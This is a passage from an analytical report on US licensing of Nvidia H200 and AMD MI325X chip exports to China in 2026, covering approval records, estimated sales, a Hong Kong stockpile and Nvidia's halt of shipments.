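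ByteDance alone reportedly wanted more than 200,000 H200s, and if it had been free to buy them, it could have sharply cut its orders from the Chinese chipmaker Cambricon. Wu Zihao, a former TSMC engineer who runs Ronghe Semiconductor, told a Chinese outlet, in remarks translated by ChinaTalk, that Cambricon had shipped 70,000 to 80,000 chips in 2025 and would probably ship 150,000 in 2026. Shares in Cambricon and Hygon, another Chinese chipmaker, fell after Trump's announcement.

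Wu still thought that Chinese chipmakers could grow in the short term, because Chinese cloud companies needed at least four million chips and domestic suppliers made far fewer. Wu thought the greater danger was that dependence on Nvidia's software could become permanent. *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, had published a similar warning about CUDA in July 2025. American officials hoped for this dependence, so both governments seem to have believed Huang's argument about developers.

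Beijing probably let some H200s in because its leading laboratories needed them. Protectionism alone would have justified a complete ban. Shi Shenchang, an export-control lawyer in Shanghai, told Feng that Chinese chips were unlikely to fill the gap in computing power soon. The Information's sources also attributed the July decision to soaring demand. High mainland prices in October 2026 suggest a shortage, at least of chips that are good at training. Xiang Ligang, a well-known Chinese technology commentator, had argued in December 2025 that there was no shortage and that some computing centers stood partly idle.

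Distrust of American supply probably also mattered after Washington's reversals on the H20 in 2025. *Economic Daily* argued that temporarily relaxing the rules could not restore trust. But distrust is a weak reason to refuse chips that are already for sale, because the United States cannot take back an H200 that is running in Shenzhen. A buyer who expects another ban should import as many as possible before it comes. Distrust is a better reason to avoid years of dependence on Nvidia's software, and avoiding that dependence would also help Chinese chipmakers.

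Unlike most of the other explanations, security concerns are documented in an official act. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20 in July 2025, alleging "backdoor" risks and citing the country's cybersecurity and data laws. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. American politicians made the concern more believable by proposing that exported chips report their location. Security can explain why officials barred customer data from the H200s and considered keeping the chips out of finance, energy and the public sector. It explains the cap on the number of chips less well, because even 10,000 compromised chips inside Tencent would be a serious problem.

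There is less evidence that Beijing limited purchases as a bargaining tactic. Reuters wrote in January that the customs block might be a tactic in talks with Washington, but its sources did not know whether it was. Caixin's *Beijing's H200 Chip Dilemma* (2025) describes Trump's decision as part of an exchange of "rare earths for chips", which suggests that some Chinese observers saw the H200 as something China had already won. If Beijing was holding back approvals to get more, the May summit was an obvious time to grant them, yet its reported easing came two months later. Trivium China thought that the July plan would let Trump claim a success while Beijing conceded little. That would have suited Beijing, but it doesn't show that officials set the limits to achieve it.

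## Licenses granted, chips sold and Nvidia's halt

BIS does not normally publish its license decisions, so for most of 2026 outsiders relied on unnamed sources to learn what the United States had agreed to send, as they did to learn what Beijing would let in. On 19 November, the House Foreign Affairs Committee released records of the applications. Exporters had asked to send 3,444,160 chips to buyers in China, and BIS had approved 879,868, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026).

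Both totals come from a BIS summary dated 11 May 2026 and cover Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, starting in December 2025. The approved total counts chips that sellers had permission to export, whether or not buyers had ordered them or manufacturers had made them.

### What exporters asked for and what they got

The committee singled out four buyers on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Their figures below come from Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD Temsilciler Meclisi, Çin'e yapay zeka çipi ihracatına yönelik lisans bilgilerini yayımladı*. The row for all other buyers shows the totals minus these four buyers' figures.

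| Buyer | Chips requested | Chips approved by 11 May 2026 | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba and subsidiaries | 948,950 | 75,000 | 8% |
| Tencent and subsidiaries | 150,000 | 150,000 | 100% |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 43,000 | 100% |
| BYD | 4,000 | 4,000 | 100% |
| All other buyers | 2,298,210 | 607,868 | 26% |
| Total | 3,444,160 | 879,868 | 26% |

Alibaba's 75,000 matches a limit that Reuters had already reported. According to a May summary of that report by TrendForce, a market research firm, each approved customer could buy up to 75,000 H200s. Baidu and BYD requested fewer and got all they asked for. Tencent got exactly twice the limit, possibly because BIS counted a subsidiary as a separate customer or allowed 75,000 chips from each manufacturer. The Financial Times' August figure of up to 100,000 chips per company doesn't fit the records. The records are better evidence unless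 BIS issued larger licenses after May.

The number of H200s Tencent requested is less certain than the number approved. J News Network reports that Nvidia applied on 19 December 2025 to send Tencent 445,000 H200s, almost three times Anadolu's figure for all of Tencent's requests. Nvidia may have reduced the application before BIS compiled its summary. If the larger figure is right, BIS approved about a third of the chips Tencent requested.

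Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, saw the totals as a sign of restraint because BIS had approved only about one chip in four. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said that BIS "seemed to approve licenses for advanced chips to China with little scrutiny", according to Inquisitr. The approval rate is weak evidence for Rasgon's view. Alibaba accounts for a third of the chips that BIS had not approved, and a flat limit per customer would explain that cut even if BIS had not looked closely at the company. Exporters who expected BIS to cut their requests also had a reason to ask for more than they needed. Some of the unapproved chips may have been in applications that officials were still considering in May.

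The middlemen named in the applications give Meeks's criticism better support. Nvidia had to name companies that might install the chips in data centers, and all but two of its applications listed Maginfra, Beijing New Matrix Information Technologies, ZTE Kangxun Telecom and Lenovo. Committee chairman Brian Mast called Maginfra and New Matrix "fake companies" and suspected smuggling fronts. The New York Times had reported that both had empty offices and ties to companies under national-security sanctions. Neither company replied to CNBC's questions.

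Being named in an application does not show that a company received any chips, and Mast said only that it would be a serious concern "if BIS approved" sales to these companies. But Nvidia and AMD, which have an interest in making the sales, rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every application, so the ratings can't help officials tell risky sales from safe ones.

Nvidia said that the review had taken more than half a year and that the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes. BIS said that several agencies take part in its decisions and that it had told Congress about denials as well as approvals.

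### The "Approved, not shipped" label

BIS marked the approved licenses "Approved, not shipped" in the records. This probably means that the exporter had permission on 11 May but had not yet used it.

On 24 February 2026, David Peters, the Commerce Department's assistant secretary for export enforcement, testified that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In May, TrendForce reported that no approved buyer had received any.

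The label applies only to that date, and shipments began within about two months, so it doesn't show how many of the 879,868 chips eventually shipped. The total for 2026 may also be higher if BIS licensed more chips over the summer. According to Forkast, Reuters reported on 14 July that the United States had cleared ZTE Kangxun and Maginfra to buy H200s, and a subsidiary of the Chinese software company Kingsoft to buy AMD chips. Nvidia's earlier applications already listed ZTE Kangxun and Maginfra as installers, so these approvals may have added few chips or none to the May total.

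### When the buyers joined the Pentagon's list

The Pentagon has listed Tencent as a Chinese military company since January 2025, so BIS knew of that designation when it approved the company's 150,000 chips. The Pentagon also named Alibaba, Baidu and BYD in a February 2026 list, withdrew that list, and named them again in June, according to ServerNews' *Власти США разрешили продать ИИ-ускорители Tencent, Baidu и Alibaba* (2026). BIS had approved those three companies' licenses by 11 May, when they were not listed.

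That is a good defense on who was formally listed, but a weaker one on what officials knew. The Defense Department takes part in reviewing export licenses and had already published the three names once, so officials who approved the sales after February should have known that a second listing was likely. A listing doesn't prohibit a license under the January rule, but it gives reviewers a reason to examine more closely who will use the chips.

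The four companies' approvals add up to 272,000 chips, or 31 percent of the total. Chris McGuire, the former State Department official, called it "astonishing" that over 30 percent of the AI chips sent to China had gone to companies the Pentagon had designated, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). His percentage is right for approvals, but none of these chips had shipped by the date of the records.

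The approval rates lend some support to his broader doubt about whether the Commerce Department did a serious security review. BIS approved 24 percent of the chips requested for the four companies and 26 percent of those requested for all other buyers. Being on the list, or about to return to it, seems to have made little difference. The comparison is crude, though, because Alibaba's request dominates it and BIS may have attached stricter conditions to some licenses than to others.

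### AMD's share and the volume cap

Almost 580,000 of the approved chips were Nvidia's, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Political Wire's *Officials Approved Sale of 580,000 Nvidia Chips to China* (2026). The records cover only two manufacturers, so the remaining 300,000 or so were AMD's.

AMD's part is larger than it looks, because the MI325X has about 1.3 times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H200:

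AMD: 300,000 × 20,900 ÷ 15,824 = about 396,000 H200 equivalents

Nvidia: about 580,000 H200s

Total: about 976,000 H200 equivalents

Nvidia's approvals are well within every estimate of its volume cap, which analysts put at between 787,500 and about one million H200s. But BIS seems to have approved about ten times as many AMD chips as AMD's estimated cap would allow. The Institute for Progress estimated that including the MI325X would raise the number of chips allowed from 787,500 to about 817,000, which implies a cap of roughly 30,000 for AMD. The Center for a New American Security's estimate implies nearly the same number.

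One possible explanation is that AMD had sold far more MI325Xs in the United States than the analysts thought. To export 300,000 under the cap, it would need to have shipped about 600,000 to American users, but the institute estimated about 60,000. Officials may also have approved quantities above the cap, since the rule presumes that such requests will be denied but doesn't prohibit approving them. Or BIS may have granted large licenses and planned to apply the cap when the chips were shipped. Any of these explanations would affect how far the cap can be relied on as a security limit, though critics have focused much less on it than on the approvals for Tencent and Alibaba.

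Investors may have been more surprised by AMD's part in the program than by Nvidia's. On the day of the release, AMD's shares fell 7.7 percent and Nvidia's 3.3 percent, while the Nasdaq index fell 2.2 percent. AMD said only that it complies with US export laws.

### Sales from July to October

On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far". He said shipments had begun but the number was "very few", as Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters.

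In August Nvidia reported that H200 sales to China had been at most about 1 percent of its data-center revenue in the quarter that ended in late July. That is an estimated $0.9 billion at most, based on the next quarter's results. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) gives total revenue of $115.8 billion for that next quarter, up 20 percent, which implies about $96.5 billion for the July quarter. The estimate assumes that data centers accounted for 93 percent of the July quarter's revenue, as they did in the following quarter.

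Sales then rose quickly. In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China, or 2.2 percent of its $107.6 billion in data-center revenue. Rasgon called the H200 shipments "a rounding error" compared with the size of the market. That fairly describes Nvidia's finances but is less useful for measuring security risk, because a buyer can train a large model on 10,000 chips.

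Licensed Hopper chips were also only a small part of Nvidia's business with Chinese customers, so stopping H200 shipments did not mean that Nvidia had left China. Inquisitr reports that customers in China and Hong Kong provided about $11 billion that quarter, or about 9.5 percent of Nvidia's total revenue. Licensed products made up 22 percent of that $11 billion. The other $8.6 billion or so could include gaming cards, networking equipment and less powerful chips that need no license, and some of it may have been for products that ended up in other countries.

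### Do the figures agree?

Nvidia published a dollar figure but not the number of chips, so comparing it with the licenses requires assuming a price per chip. The best guide is the $27,000 reported for Chinese orders. A range of $25,000 to $32,000 allows for discounts and for buyers paying some of the tariff.

$2.4 billion ÷ $32,000 = 75,000 chips

$2.4 billion ÷ $25,000 = 96,000 chips

At $27,000 per chip, the estimate is about 89,000 chips. The number could be lower if Nvidia sold some of the chips with other equipment, and higher if the total includes cheaper Hopper chips such as the H20. At the same prices, the $0.9 billion ceiling for the July quarter corresponds to 28,000 to 36,000 chips.

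| What the figure counts | Chips | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Requested, Nvidia and AMD | 3,444,160 | to 11 May 2026 |
| Licensed, Nvidia and AMD | 879,868 | to 11 May 2026 |
| Licensed, Nvidia only | almost 580,000 | to 11 May 2026 |
| Sold by Nvidia (estimate) | at most about 28,000 to 36,000 | quarter to late July 2026 |
| Sold by Nvidia (estimate) | about 75,000 to 96,000 | quarter to 25 October 2026 |
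| Delivered | about 10,000 each to several companies | by November 2026 |
| Stored in Hong Kong | about 600,000 | November 2026 |

The sales agree reasonably well with Kessler's testimony and the reported deliveries. Kessler spoke less than two weeks before the July quarter ended. If Nvidia completed both of the first large deliveries, about 10,000 chips each to ByteDance and Tencent, in those last days, it would have booked about $540 million at $27,000 a chip. That is 0.6 percent of data-center revenue, below the reported ceiling and consistent with "very few" chips in mid-July. If the share was close to 1 percent, Nvidia must have shipped around 30,000 chips, most of them in under two weeks, which would be fast but not impossible for chips already in stock.

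The October quarter fits too. If most of the ten or so companies that the United States had cleared by May received about 10,000 chips each, deliveries would total around 75,000 to 96,000. This is a rough check, because Reuters' sources said only that "several" internet companies had received that many.

Even at the top of these ranges, Nvidia sold about 132,000 chips over the two quarters, or 23 percent of the number it had licenses for in May.

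The Hong Kong stockpile is much harder to reconcile with the other figures. It contains about 600,000 chips, more than six times the number Nvidia sold in the October quarter.

The most likely explanation is that Nvidia still owned most of the chips. A company normally records revenue when control passes to the customer, so chips in its own warehouse, or with a distributor that has not bought them, don't count as revenue. Chinese buyers had good reason to leave the chips there. James (2026) notes in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each company's licensed allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

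But ownership doesn't explain how so many chips got to Hong Kong. US export rules treat the city as part of China, so Nvidia needs a license to send H200s there. The stockpile and the chips already sold add up to at least 675,000, well above the almost 580,000 that BIS had approved for Nvidia by May. Nearly all 600,000 chips would also have had to arrive in less than four months, because, according to Quaggin's account, Kessler's July statement covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland.

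BIS may have approved more Nvidia chips after 11 May. Reuters' two sources may have overestimated the stockpile, or they may have counted chips set aside for Chinese customers, some of which were still in Taiwan or the United States. The last explanation fits the Financial Times' August figure of about 500,000 chips, which covered chips Nvidia held mainly for Chinese buyers. None of these explanations has been confirmed. The licensed and sold figures are more reliable than the stockpile figure because they come from official records and company accounts, while the stockpile figure comes from unnamed sources.

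### The halt

On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer and interim chief executive, told investors that "we are no longer shipping" licensed Hopper data-center products to China. Kress did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne. Two days later, after the committee released its records, Nvidia repeated that it had stopped shipping despite having some licenses, and said its limited shipments had been legal and authorized by BIS.

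Nvidia expected revenue of about $130 billion for the quarter ending in late January 2027 and assumed no revenue from AI chips for data centers in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The forecast alone would be weak evidence of a halt, since Nvidia had also left China's data centers out of its forecasts in 2025. But it suggests that the company was not counting on selling the chips in Hong Kong that winter. Nvidia can easily absorb the loss. Another $2.4 billion would have been less than 2 percent of expected revenue, which is within the forecast's margin of error of 3 percent, or $3.9 billion.

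Beijing's import limits are one possible reason for Nvidia's halt. If hundreds of thousands of H200s were already waiting for permission to enter the mainland, Nvidia had little to gain by sending more. Patrick Moorhead, a technology analyst, told CNBC that sales had been limited because Beijing had not authorized imports. The limits explain a pause in new shipments fairly well, but they are a weaker explanation for why Nvidia would give up the smaller deliveries Beijing had been allowing, which had just brought in $2.4 billion.

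Political pressure in Washington could explain Nvidia's halt. Congress was preparing hearings and a bill that might cancel existing licenses, and Nvidia may have decided that about 2 percent of its data-center revenue was not worth the trouble. There is no public evidence that BIS revoked the licenses. Nvidia said it stopped "despite receiving some licenses," which sounds more like its own decision, though officials could have pressured it privately.

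Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive the week before the announcement, and Kress was presenting the first quarterly results since then. Eastmoney's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026) reports that the board told investors it did not intend to reinstate Huang and had begun looking for a successor. On the same day, Nvidia announced a board committee to oversee national-security policy, export controls and trade risk, according to Technopolis News. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes Harvey Jones, the board's newly appointed chair, as saying that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace". These steps show that the board was paying more attention to export controls, but not that it ordered the halt. Kress did not say when the last shipment had left, so Nvidia may have stopped before Huang resigned.

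On 16 November, the day before Kress spoke, the Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access, which requires licenses for large data centers abroad that rent computing power to Chinese companies. BIS said that the Treasury Department and the White House National Security Council had directed and written it. BIS normally writes export-control rules itself, so this suggests that senior officials wanted a tighter policy quickly.

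The rule did not prohibit H200 sales to China. If anything, it gave Chinese companies more reason to want the chips, because it restricted their main legal way of using better ones. Nvidia had never depended on licensed Hopper sales, but Asian data centers that serve Chinese AI laboratories were buying its newest chips, so the rule may have mattered more to the company than the H200 program did. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, wrote in November that Nvidia "did nothing to assuage growing concerns" about its sales to those data centers.
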